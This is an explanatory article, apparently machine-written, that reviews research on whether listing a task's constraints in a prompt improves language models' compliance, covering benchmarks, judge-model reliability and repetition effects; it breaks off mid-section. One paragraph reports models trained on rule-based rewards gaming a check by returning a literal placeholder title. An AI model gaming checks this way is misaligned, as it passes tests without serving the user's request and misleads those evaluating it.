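# Whether listing a task's constraints in the prompt makes language models follow them better

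## What does it mean to list a task's constraints, and how is compliance measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Requests seldom ask for only one thing. Someone who wants a product description may also want it to be under 100 words, in British spelling and without exclamation marks, and a model can easily write a good description that is 140 words long. Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, estimate that 30% of real requests to AI assistants include constraints like these. A popular remedy is to list each constraint separately in the prompt. Whether this works depends on exactly what is changed in the prompt and how success is measured, so both need to be defined before any results are discussed.

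### One request, taken apart

One user asked an assistant for a Twitter post that would mock humanity "in a funny and mean tone", promote AI, have a holiday theme and contain "no hashtags". Ferraz and colleagues gave the request to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Mistral 7B Instruct. All four wrote a passable holiday joke, but all four also added hashtags, which in GPT-4-Turbo's case was "#NoTagNeeded". These models are old now, but the failure is still a useful example because "no hashtags" is clear and easy to follow.

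Taken apart by hand, the request looks something like this:

- Task: write a Twitter post that makes fun of humanity and promotes AI.
- Context: none.
- Constraints: (1) use no hashtags; (2) be funny; (3) be mean; (4) give the post a holiday theme.

"Promote AI" could equally be treated as a fifth constraint rather than as part of the task, because the user's sentence doesn't specify which it is. A post that doesn't promote AI fails the user either way, but the failure is counted as a missed constraint only if "promote AI" is on the list.

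Ferraz and colleagues built RealInstruct, a collection of real users' requests, around the distinction between task, context and constraints. They define the task as the main thing the model has to do, and the context as the facts, circumstances or input that help the model understand the task. A constraint is a condition or limit on the output, such as its length, format, content or style. If the task is to summarise a research paper, the paper is the context and a maximum of 150 words is a constraint. They also say a constraint should be actionable, so that someone can check a response against it, and self-contained, so that the checker can understand it without reading the others.

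A constraint here is a requirement written in the prompt. Requirements also include things people want but never write down.

### How a model decomposes a request, and where it slips

Splitting requests by hand is tedious, so researchers have a model do it. Ferraz and colleagues told GPT-4 that an instruction implicitly contains a task, a context and constraints, and asked it to rewrite the instruction as only those three parts, leaving the context empty if there was none. Their prompt then gave five worked examples, each showing the user's original wording followed by the three parts, with the constraints in a numbered list. The new instruction came last, GPT-4 continued the pattern, and a short program split its output at the labels. GPT-4 decomposed instructions more accurately when it had to separate task from context, although the researchers recombined the two for all later steps. When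 a model decomposed a request for its own use, they asked only for the list of constraints.

The authors then reviewed 302 of GPT-4's decompositions and had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of them. That is a lot, particularly since their guidelines told reviewers to leave a decomposition alone unless the flaw would interfere with judging a response. The GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, and a current model would presumably do better. The kinds of error still matter because people who write their own lists make them too.

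A list of constraints can omit something the user asked for. One user in RealInstruct wanted a week's worth of things to do on the big island of Hawaii, "such as hiking, surfing, and must try restaurants". The decomposition has a constraint about hikes and one about restaurants, but none about surfing. A list can also add a constraint the user never asked for. For the holiday post, it might well include a sensible-sounding limit such as "stay under 280 characters".

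Other constraints are kept but worded so that nobody can check them. A user who wanted a rap about AI wrote that a very catchy chorus "would be cool", and this became "The song may have a very catchy chorus", a condition that no song could violate. Sometimes the user's own request is vague, as when a sales manager wanted an email of "high complexity and burstiness".

Incorrect paraphrases are harder to spot. For a brochure about anger, a user asked for advice on how to "communicate more effectively and get angry". RealInstruct's list of constraints replaces "get angry" with "manage anger". The user almost certainly meant that, but when such a guess is wrong, a response can satisfy every constraint on the list without giving the user what they wanted.

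RealInstruct keeps only the first message of each conversation, so it cannot contain outdated constraints. These appear when someone changes a request from 100 words to 200 but the list still includes the 100-word requirement. They also accumulate in long prompts that a team inherits and never trims.

The same request can also be divided into different numbers of constraints. One user wanted a blog post about toasters that answered eleven questions. The worked example in the decomposition prompt turns those questions into eight constraints, but the dataset lists ten for the same request. The guidelines tell reviewers to break up unrelated conditions and remove redundant ones. Reviewers must judge which conditions are unrelated, so any score that counts constraints depends partly on their judgment.

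### Four changes that go by the same name

"Listing the constraints" can mean any of four changes to the prompt, and results are hard to interpret without knowing which change was made. The table shows each one applied to the holiday post.

| Change | The prompt afterwards | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turning prose into a list | A one-line task, then the four conditions as numbered items, in place of the user's sentence | No information; only the layout differs |
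| Restating the constraints as a list | The user's sentence, then the same four conditions as numbered items | No information; each condition now appears twice |
| Stating an omitted requirement | The user's sentence plus "use no emoji" | A condition the model had no way of knowing |
| Giving a general reminder | The user's sentence plus "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" | No information, and no condition by name |

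All four holiday posts contained emoji. A user who dislikes emoji could fairly complain about the hashtags but not the emoji, because the prompt never mentioned emoji. Adding "use no emoji" would probably fix that, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether lists help, since an ordinary sentence can give the same instruction.

Listing a task's constraints after the original wording repeats each one closer to where the response begins. If compliance rises, the cause could be the repetition, the position or the list format, and researchers can identify it only by varying one of these at a time.

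The general reminder is a useful control because it adds so little to the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues use it as their baseline. With that one sentence added, Mistral satisfied every constraint on 76.8% of RealInstruct requests, up from 75.2%. The gain is small, but if an experiment compares a careful list only with a bare prompt, some of the improvement attributed to the list might have come from a one-sentence reminder alone.

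In practice, the four changes happen together. For example, someone turning a paragraph into a list might notice that they forgot to mention the audience, add it, and then credit the bullet points for any improvement, though the added information may have caused it.

### Three ways to count a success

A short program can check whether a response meets some constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote such checks for 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, the absence of commas and output in the JSON data format. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains 541 prompts with these constraints. They attached one to three constraints to a simple request, had a model remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

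A program that checks compliance can fail a response over formatting. If a user wants an email to end with a certain postscript and the model puts it in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore score each response twice. For the strict score, they check the response as it stands. For the loose score, they check eight versions of it, with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed in every combination (including none), and accept the response if any version passes. A response can therefore pass the loose check despite an opening like "Sure, here it is:" or a slightly excessive length, if deleting a line fixes the problem.

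Zhou and colleagues call a single condition an "instruction", so their instruction-level accuracy is constraint-level compliance, the share of single constraints that responses satisfy. Their prompt-level accuracy is instruction-level compliance, the share of responses that satisfy every constraint of the request. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of single constraints, and 76.9% of its responses satisfied every constraint.

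Rule-based checks give the same result every time, but they don't test whether a response serves the purpose of the request. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which trains models with such checks as the reward, gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A model can pass by returning the literal placeholder "<<title>>". On prompts designed to catch such tricks, the paper reports them 14.5% of the time, and 7.6% when the model was also rewarded for serving the purpose of the request.

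A larger concern is that IFEval's constraints rarely match what real users ask for. Only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct fall under IFEval's 25 types, according to Ferraz and colleagues, and 11 of those types never appear there. Real users want an essay to cover both sides of an argument, or advice to suit a five-year-old, but they rarely ask for text without commas. IFEval prompts also contain only 1.4 constraints on average, so the benchmark is poorly suited to measuring the effect of listing them.

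Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, replace the program with questions. Experts wrote a set of yes/no questions for each of 500 instructions, 2,250 questions in all. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It yields eight questions, such as whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is just one sentence long. A single review of two sentences makes the answer to the latter "no". The score, which they call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR), is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions:

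$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is constraint-level compliance, except that the questions also cover the task itself ("Does the generated text include hotel reviews?"). Models rarely get the task wrong, so these questions probably raise the score a little.

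People seem to agree more when they are asked narrow questions. Three experts rated five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues then compared how often the experts agreed on which of two models had done better. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.284 for the scale and 0.532 for the questions. The experts always used the scale first, so some of the improvement may come from their already knowing the responses when they reached the questions.

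RealInstruct, the third instrument, has a test set of 302 real requests with 1,055 constraints, about 3.5 per request. A program can't check most of these constraints, so a language model, called the judge model, checks the response against one constraint at a time.

The choice between the two compliance measures matters more than it looks. Take three instructions:

| Instruction | Constraints | Satisfied | All satisfied? |
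|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 2 | No |
| C | 5 | 3 | No |

Constraint-level compliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and instruction-level compliance is 1 out of 3, or 33%. If a better prompt gets the model to satisfy one more constraint, constraint-level compliance rises to 80% regardless of which constraint it is. Instruction-level compliance rises to 67% if that constraint is in B, but stays at 33% if it is in C, where another constraint still fails.

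Constraint-level and instruction-level compliance can move in opposite directions. In one version of the correction pipeline that Ferraz and colleagues tested, constraint-level compliance rose by 0.3 points while instruction-level compliance fell by 1.6 points.

The gap between the measures also gives some indication of how failures are spread across requests. GPT-4 met 91.9% of the constraints in RealInstruct. If each constraint failed independently, a request with 3.5 constraints would have all of them met about 74% of the time (0.919^3.5). The measured instruction-level figure was 78.8%. Part of the difference arises because requests vary in their number of constraints, and the rest would be consistent with failures being concentrated in a few difficult requests. The instruction-level figure is the one that matters to someone who needs a usable holiday post, but it is nearly useless for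 finding out which conditions a model misses.

### How far to trust a judge model

Early tests of judge models were encouraging. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority answer on 89% of the questions, compared with 84% for paid crowd workers. Using GPT-4 cost about $19, while the experts cost $1,416.

But accuracy overstates how good a judge is when most constraints are met. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints that people had labelled as met, partly met or not met. The judges, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled between 77% and 86% correctly. Because 555 of the 653 constraints were met, a judge that always gave that label would score 85%. Only three of the eleven configurations beat that score, each by less than a percentage point.

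A judge needs to catch violations, and a suitable measure of this is the F1 score for violated constraints. It combines the share of violations that the judge finds with the share of its reported violations that are real, and a perfect score is 1. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) had 22 judge models assess responses to 842 instructions, and had a new group of people do the constraint-by-constraint part of the task. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, nearly matched the people on satisfied constraints (0.909 against 0.923) but fell further behind on violated ones (0.681 against 0.744). GPT-5.1 scored 0.610 on violated constraints, and the open model Qwen-3-32B scored only 0.336. Judges did comparatively well on constraints about numbers and format, and had the most trouble with style and with constraints that depend on a social situation.

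The human figure of 0.744 is also modest, since deciding whether a post is "mean" is partly a matter of opinion. When Ferraz and colleagues had two pools of crowd workers label the same 982 constraints, the kappa between them was 0.44. Their chosen judge, GPT-4-Turbo with written reasoning before each verdict, scored 65.5% on violations by the same kind of measure, just under the weaker human group (66.9%) and well under the stronger (75.9%). So on open-ended constraints, a good judge model is roughly as reliable as a mediocre human annotator, which is enough to rank models whose compliance differs widely.

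If listing constraints improves compliance, a lenient judge makes the improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge passes a share *a* of the constraints that a response meets and wrongly passes a share *b* of those it violates. If true compliance is *c*, the judge reports *ac + b(1 − c)*. When a change of prompt raises true compliance from *c₁* to *c₂*, the measured gain is *(a − b)(c₂ − c₁)*. For example, with plausible values of 0.95 for *a* and 0.35 for *b*, a real gain of five points is measured as three. Lee and colleagues found such leniency in their judges, which labelled partly met constraints as fully met more often than they recognised them as partial.

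This arithmetic assumes that the judge errs equally often under both prompts, which may not be true. A model that receives a numbered list may answer in neat matching parts, which could look more compliant than the same content in a paragraph. In a similar test, Lee and colleagues reworded or rearranged responses without changing which constraints they met, and the judges still changed between 3.6% and 7.5% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the layout of the judge's own prompt, such as the order of the constraints, changed between 2.9% and 10.5%. Even on identical input, five runs gave at least one differing verdict on 2.9% of the constraints for the most consistent judge and 35.4% for the least consistent. Some of these changes corrected earlier mistakes, and over many constraints they partly cancel out. Still, a gain of a point or two is doubtful if it rests on one judge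 model and one run. A gain of the same size on IFEval avoids this problem because IFEval doesn't use a judge model.

### What the developers advise

OpenAI ties its prompting advice to particular models. *Using GPT-6* has a section of best practices for that generation, as the guides to earlier models had for theirs. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes the guide to GPT-5.5, in which OpenAI tells developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt. OpenAI says old prompts spell out the process in detail because earlier models needed the help, and that with a newer model the same detail can "add noise" or produce "overly mechanical answers". The blogger summarizes this as "describe the destination, don't draw the map" and finds almost the same advice at Anthropic. In its guide for everyday users, OpenAI similarly tells them to start with the result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's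 new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

OpenAI's complaint is about instructions on how to go about the work, not about lists in general. "No hashtags" is a condition on the result, and a user who leaves it out can hardly expect the model to guess it. "Brainstorm ten jokes, rank them, then write up the best" prescribes a process. A long inherited prompt usually contains both kinds of instruction, along with conditions that somebody added to fix a fault in a model since retired. The guide to GPT-5.5 implies that keeping those leftover conditions has drawbacks.

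## How much does compliance rise when a constraint list is added to the prompt?

The most direct measurement comes from *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, a Capital One study by Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026). Two open models answered the same 500 prompts with and without a constraint list, and average compliance was about nine points higher with the list. This gain is hard to interpret because the researchers drew the lists from the questions that a judge model later used to score the responses, rather than from the prompts.

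### From scoring questions to a list

The prompts are the 500 instructions of InfoBench. Qin and colleagues divided that benchmark into an Easy Set of 252 short instructions, with 2.7 scoring questions each on average, and a Hard Set of 248 longer ones, with 6.3. (Purpura and colleagues credit the questions to a language model, but according to Qin and colleagues one expert wrote them and another checked them.)

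Purpura and colleagues had a model turn every question into a command that begins with "Ensure". Three of the eight questions for the hotel-review instruction came out like this:

| Question for the judge | Constraint in the prompt |
|---|---|
| "Does the generated text include hotel reviews?" | "Ensure the generated text includes hotel reviews." |
| "Is each of the generated hotel reviews just one sentence long?" | "Ensure that each of the generated hotel reviews is just one sentence long." |
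| "Is the summarization in the generated text composed of two sentences?" | "Ensure the summarization in the generated text is composed of exactly two sentences." |

The conversion is nearly mechanical, although the "exactly" in the last row is new. The full prompt for the hotel reviews then has five parts, in this order:

1. A role: "You are a writing assistant."
2. The original instruction, unchanged, with its request for ten reviews and a summary.
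3. A lead-in: "Ensure your draft complies with all of the following requirements."
4. The eight "Ensure" constraints, one after another.
5. A final line telling the model to return only the output that the task requires.

Any text the instruction applies to, such as a blog post that needs a title, follows in a separate message.

Purpura and colleagues left the list out of the baseline prompt. They don't print that prompt, so they may have removed the final line too. That could matter a little, because a chatty opening such as "Here are your reviews" can break a constraint on its own.

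Each model wrote three responses to each prompt, with some randomness in the wording. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each response on one question at a time, from 0 ("completely disagree") to 10 ("completely agree"), with 5 meaning "neutral" and 8 "somewhat agree". Purpura and colleagues divided the scores by ten and averaged them, first over the constraints of a response, then over the three responses, then over the prompts.

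### A gain of about nine points

| Model | Without the list | With the list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.90% | 91.63% | 9.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.59% | 91.50% | 8.91 |

For both models, the list closed slightly more than half of the gap to 100% compliance. Purpura and colleagues give no margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Even if the list's effect had a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the average over 500 prompts would have a standard error of only about 1.3 points.

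The percentages are averages of graded scores, so they can rise without any violated constraint becoming a satisfied one. Suppose the judge had given half of all constraints an 8 without the list and a 10 with it, and scored the rest the same both times. The average would rise by ten points, more than either model gained, although the judge already "somewhat agreed" that those constraints were met. The real gains surely come from a mixture of higher scores for constraints already met and newly met constraints, so a nine-point gain doesn't mean that nine more constraints in every hundred went from broken to met. Qin and colleagues' yes/no scoring avoids this problem.

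The paper reports instruction-level compliance, the share of prompts with a perfect score, only for prompts that include the list. It was 48.5% for Mixtral and 51.7% for Llama overall, about 70% for both models on the Easy Set, and 27% for Mixtral and 30% for Llama on the Hard Set. This is a strict standard, since a single 8 on one constraint in one of the three responses rules out a perfect score. Purpura and colleagues don't give the matching figures without the list because the comparison is only a preliminary to their main subject, a workflow that rewrites the listed constraints. These results therefore don't show how much the list raised the share of perfect scores.

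The measured gain also depends on the judge's reliability. Two people rated a subset of 100 prompts and agreed with each other 96% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them 81% of the time and with the other 79%. Purpura and colleagues take this as support for the judge's reliability, which seems generous, since a judge that passed everything could have agreed with them as often if most constraints were met. However, it's unclear how the researchers turned scores from 0 to 10 into agreement, and 80% would be more impressive if they required a close numerical match. The judge's errors could have shrunk the gain through leniency or inflated it through a preference for responses laid out like the list.

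### Did the list disclose the test?

The model that received the list could read, almost word for word, what the judge would check. This seems to matter little for the hotel reviews, since the instruction already contains all eight conditions. But another instruction only asks the model to solve a given Sudoku puzzle, and its list adds that the solution must leave no blanks and that the model must copy the numbers already in the grid without changing them. A small model may not infer these requirements, though any person would. Purpura and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,250 constraints go beyond the instruction in this way.

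Even a list that adds nothing to an instruction can show which parts of it count. One prompt, for interesting names for a business's YouTube channel, includes the advice "Take some time to brainstorm your ideas." Its list has three constraints, which are that the response must contain names, that they must be interesting, and that they must fit the description of the business. The list omits brainstorming, which the judge doesn't score.

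A list that matches the scoring questions is a very good list, not cheating in the ordinary sense. Qin and colleagues' experts wrote the questions as a fair account of what each instruction demands, and people who write prompts usually know what they will check the response for. But real lists are worse. GPT-4's lists for RealInstruct often needed correction, and a user who forgets to list a condition will still be annoyed when the response misses it. The nine points are therefore better read as what a near-perfect list can achieve when responses are scored only on what the list mentions.

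*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model revises answers to 254 health questions using a list of criteria. When the list consists of the physicians' own scoring criteria, the paper calls the condition an "Oracle" upper bound. For the lower bound, the model criticises and revises the answer without any criteria. These labels would suit Purpura and colleagues' two conditions well, although those involve answering a prompt rather than revising a draft.

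*EvoRubrics* (2026) had models write criteria for a good answer to a health question without seeing the scoring criteria. It put the models' criteria at the start of the prompt and scored the resulting answers on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with its own scoring criteria. The score for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model than Mixtral or Llama 3.1, rose from 33.0 with the plain prompt to 37.6 with its criteria added. The score for Qwen3-32B fell from 32.1 to 31.4, while the score for the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 25.9 to 43.6.

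That last jump is suspicious because it puts an 8-billion-parameter model well ahead of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which suggests that something besides the criteria changed. The plain and guided scores come from separate tables, which don't show whether the same model wrote both the criteria and the answer. The criteria also differ from a constraint list, which normally records what the user asked for, because they are guesses about what a good medical answer should contain. The DeepSeek-V4-Flash result is compatible with a moderate gain from a list written without seeing the test, but it would be unwise to conclude more from it.

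### The instruction stayed in place

Purpura and colleagues kept the original instruction in the prompt, with all its constraints, and added the list after it. In the hotel prompt, for example, the requirement that each review be one sentence long appears twice. Because the task and the constraints were never separated, the experiment can't show that separating them raises compliance, as the paper concludes.

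To test whether separating the constraints from the task helps, the list has to replace the constraints in the prose. Kang and Kim (2026) ran such a test in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, as a by-product of developing a method that adjusts a model's internal processing so that the instructions have more influence on what it writes. The method required the constraints to be in a separate block, so they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the prompts of IFEval, the benchmark with rule-based checks, to put the task first and the constraints after it in a dashed list. For example, a request for two jokes about rockets became one line for the jokes, one dash for "no commas" and another for the row of asterisks between the jokes.

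To check that the rewriting hadn't biased the benchmark in favour of their method, they ran an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B on both versions. Constraint-level compliance was 82.1% with the original prompts and 81.5% with the lists, and instruction-level compliance was 74.4% and 73.5%. (Each figure averages the strict and loose scores.) The instruction-level difference of 0.9 points is about five prompts out of 541, so the lists probably had no effect on compliance.

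Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of Purpura and colleagues' two models, gained 8.9 points when the list followed the instruction and nothing when the list replaced it. However, the two experiments differ in almost everything else. IFEval prompts have only one to three constraints each, so there is little to separate, whereas InfoBench averages 4.5 scoring questions per prompt. IFEval's constraints are also mostly formal, and programs check them. GPT-4o-mini may have garbled a few constraints, which would hide a small benefit. Still, if separating the constraints by itself raised this model's score by nine points, at least a small gain should have appeared when the list replaced the instruction.

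### Repetition, length and reminders

The hotel instruction has 51 words, and the eight listed constraints add 108. The prompts in Purpura and colleagues' two conditions therefore differ in length and in how often they state each constraint, as well as in whether they include a list.

Repetition alone can have a large effect. A typical language model processes each word of a prompt using only the words before it. If the prompt appears twice, the model can use the whole first copy while processing the second. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using question-answering and mathematics benchmarks and two tasks of their own. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never made them significantly worse. Their significance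 threshold was lenient enough that chance alone would produce about seven differences in 70 tests, but chance would not produce 47 improvements and no declines.

The biggest gains came on tasks that seem designed to show the effect. In one, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, with the question placed after the names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller when the question already came before the options.

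Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt alone would help. They padded the prompt with full stops until it was as long as the doubled version, told the model to ignore them, and found no improvement. When they asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. Their explanation is that models often begin such reasoning by restating the request.

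None of these tests measured compliance with constraints, so they can't show how much of the nine points is due to repetition. Repetition also doesn't always help. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question neither improved nor worsened answers on tests of reading comprehension and factual knowledge. A constraint list falls between the two procedures, since it repeats most of the instruction in different words but none of the text the model has to work on. However, both of Purpura and colleagues' models answer without a separate reasoning stage, the setting in which Leviathan and colleagues found repetition most useful.

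The lead-in to the list is also a general reminder to comply. Such a reminder barely helped Mistral on RealInstruct, and later results are similar but erratic. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models on combinations of one to five formatting constraints, sometimes with school maths problems, and ran each combination with and without a closing reminder to follow all the instructions. Rule-based checks decided whether a response met every constraint. On average the reminder added 5.8 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek V3.1. But for o4-mini the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, depending on the combination. Each combination had only ten prompts, so a single response changes a result by about ten points, and most of that spread could be noise.

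Mittal reports a much larger effect in another experiment, where prompts carried a single constraint and an added task. With a reminder, compliance rose from 66–88% to 90–100%, but the version with the reminder also removed the original writing task. Without the reminder, the model had to complete that task, such as an essay in capital letters, and then the added task. With it, the model had only the added task and the constraint, which appeared under a heading in capitals that called it important. When the added task was one maths problem, responses averaged 624 tokens (word fragments) without the reminder and 317 with it, and keeping to capital letters is easier in a shorter text.

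### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Purpura and colleagues compared two prompts. To find out where their nine points come from, researchers would need to run the same instructions under at least five further conditions:

| Condition | The hotel-review prompt | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | The instruction, then one sentence asking the model to follow all of it | The effect of asking for compliance |
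| Padding | The instruction, then full stops to the length of the list | The effect of length |
| Verbatim repeat | The instruction three times in a row | The effect of repetition, at about the length of the "Ensure" version |
| List in the prompt's own words | The instruction, then "10 reviews", "one sentence each", "5 positive, 5 negative" and so on | The effect of a list that adds no information |
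| List in place of the prose | "Write hotel reviews", then the same list | The effect of separating task and constraints, without repetition |

If three copies of the instruction work as well as the "Ensure" list, the list is unnecessary. If the list in the prompt's own words works better than the copies, the list format itself helps. Any advantage of the "Ensure" list over the own-words list must come from the scoring questions, either because they state conditions that the instruction leaves implicit or because their wording matches the judge's criteria. Whoever writes the own-words list should therefore not see the scoring questions.

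Researchers could also test for disclosure more directly by listing four of the eight hotel constraints and scoring all eight. They could choose the four at random so that the harder constraints don't end up mostly in one group. If only the listed four improved, that would mean the list works by pointing the model to particular conditions. If the other four got worse, the list would be drawing the model's attention away from them, which is a risk for anyone who lists constraints from memory.

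The scoring also needs a yes/no verdict, which would show whether constraints go from broken to met. Several hotel constraints don't need a judge, since a program can count the reviews and check that each begins with "CUSTOMER" and a number.

The choice of models may make the biggest difference. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and both were small even then. Stronger models miss fewer constraints, so a list has less room to improve them. If the list still halved the shortfall, a model that already met 96% of its constraints would gain two points, and the gaps between the conditions in the table would be even smaller. Assuming the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment would need roughly 1,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. InfoBench has 500, so a useful test on current models would need either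 more prompts or much harder instructions.

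## Does a list help when it adds no new information?

Any benefit from a list that adds no new information is small. In the largest direct comparison of lists with prose, models scored about five points higher with lists, but the lists and the prose contained different instructions. When 15 models received the same requests as ordinary text and as bullet points, they did slightly worse with the bullet points.

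Even so, the belief that layout matters is common. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for running small language models as agents, recommends turning paragraphs of instructions into bullet points because this "significantly improves instruction-following" in small models. Its rationale is that these models lose track of requirements inside a long paragraph. But the research it cites for this is about training models on clear instructions, not about prompt layout. Converting the text to bullet points also shortens it, so a simple before-and-after test would not separate the effect of layout from the effect of length.

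A clean test would change only the line breaks and numbering of a prompt and keep its wording, order and length the same. None of the experiments below does exactly that, but they fall short in different ways, so we can still learn something by comparing them.

### Lists against prose

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from questions people had asked ChatGPT. GPT-4o added constraints on content, format, language and length, one or two at a time, and discarded contradictory combinations. It then rewrote each instruction in a form chosen at random. In the test set, 400 instructions list the constraints by number after the question, under the line "The output must follow the following rules:". Another 400 include the constraints in prose. A further 400 begin with three worked examples, which add information, so they don't test layout alone. Programs check whether each constraint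 is met.

The researchers tested 15 models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which makes 18 configurations. The table shows some of them.

| Model | List | Prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 63.00% | 52.00% | +11.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 69.50% | 59.50% | +10.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.00% | 61.00% | +8.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.00% | 32.25% | +3.75 |
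| GPT-4o | 62.50% | 59.00% | +3.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.00% | 28.00% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.00% | 64.50% | −3.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.75% | 65.25% | −3.50 |
| Mean of all 18 | 57.18% | 52.24% | +4.94 |

These figures appear to be the share of responses that satisfy every constraint in the prompt, because they are far below the same models' scores on single types of constraint. Lists scored higher than prose in 15 of the 18 configurations. The two Gemini models did better with prose, and one small model did equally well with both.

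The differences for individual models are not very reliable, because with 400 instructions in each form, the standard error of a difference is about 3.5 points. Chance could explain why Gemini did better with prose and GPT-4o did better with lists. The 15 wins out of 18 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every model answered the same 400 lists and the same 400 prose prompts. If the random draw put easier instructions in the list group, nearly every model would do better with lists.

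The instructions in this test also differ in difficulty. On average, the models fully satisfied 80.8% of those with one category of constraint, but only 36.8% of those with all four. If the list group had about 45 more of the easiest instructions than the prose group, and 45 fewer of the hardest, that alone would produce a five-point lead. The test set has 300 instructions at each of four difficulty levels, so Ye and colleagues may well have balanced the levels across the forms, but their paper gives only the total for each level.

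Having GPT-4o rewrite every instruction in both forms would have easily avoided this problem. Even a perfectly balanced draw would leave another problem, because the prose and the lists differ slightly in content.

### What happened to the prose

Ye and colleagues told GPT-4o to write the lists by extracting the question and then setting out the constraints clearly, and to write the prose versions by introducing the constraints as "descriptive explanations or clarifications". The prose versions are often wordy. One asks how to reverse engineer the game Geometry Dash and requires an answer containing JSON with at least three levels of nesting. It also includes a claim that this requirement makes the reverse engineering process detailed and comprehensive, which nested JSON doesn't really do. A sentence like that gives the model something else to act on and could easily encourage a longer answer.

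Some prose wordings of constraints are both longer and less clear. An illustration in the 2026 conference version of the paper starts with the condition that the first letter of each word in the answer must be a capital. The prose wording is "Tell me in caps, first letter of each word capitalized", but "in caps" on its own would normally mean that every letter is a capital. It also puts the condition before the question, whereas a list puts all the constraints after the question.

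Not every flaw in the prose prompts puts them at a disadvantage. GPT-4o was supposed to describe the capital-letter constraint in a prompt about the journalist Ida B. Wells, but it followed the constraint instead and capitalised every word of the prompt. This gave the model being tested an example of the style it was meant to use. In a comparable list prompt, only the question is capitalised this way.

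So the five points come from comparing a tidy list with somewhat laboured prose, not with the way most people would write the request, such as "Answer in lowercase, in at least three sentences." GPT-4o had produced plain sentences much like this one before it rewrote the instructions, but the researchers didn't test that version separately.

Their training experiment gives another reason not to treat the advantage as a general property of lists. They trained six of the configurations on 7,906 further instructions, with a reward for each constraint that a response satisfied. The training set contained almost equal numbers of lists and prose prompts. Before training, none of the six did better with prose. Afterwards, all four Qwen3 configurations did:

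| Configuration | List minus prose, before | List minus prose, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | +4.00 | −4.75 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | +11.00 | −4.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | +7.25 | −3.50 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | +6.25 | −4.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.75 | +6.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.00 | +8.50 |

A model's training seems to matter at least as much as the layout of the instructions. Training on both forms reversed which one models followed better in one family and widened the gap in the other, which would be odd if lists were simply easier to follow. The test instructions were the same before and after training, so the chance that the list versions were easier tasks can't fully explain the results.

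### The same request as bullet points

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes a paired comparison, though its main subject is what happens when a user reveals a request over several messages. To study this, the researchers had to cut complete instructions into pieces, and they wanted to check that the cutting itself did no damage.

One of their instructions is a school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. GPT-4o first marked the separate pieces of information. It then reworded each one so that it would make sense on its own, and moved the question to the front. The result was five "shards":

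- the question of how long Jay needs to get ready
- the coming fight with his sister
- the rate of 20 snowballs an hour
- the target of 60
- the loss of 2 every 15 minutes

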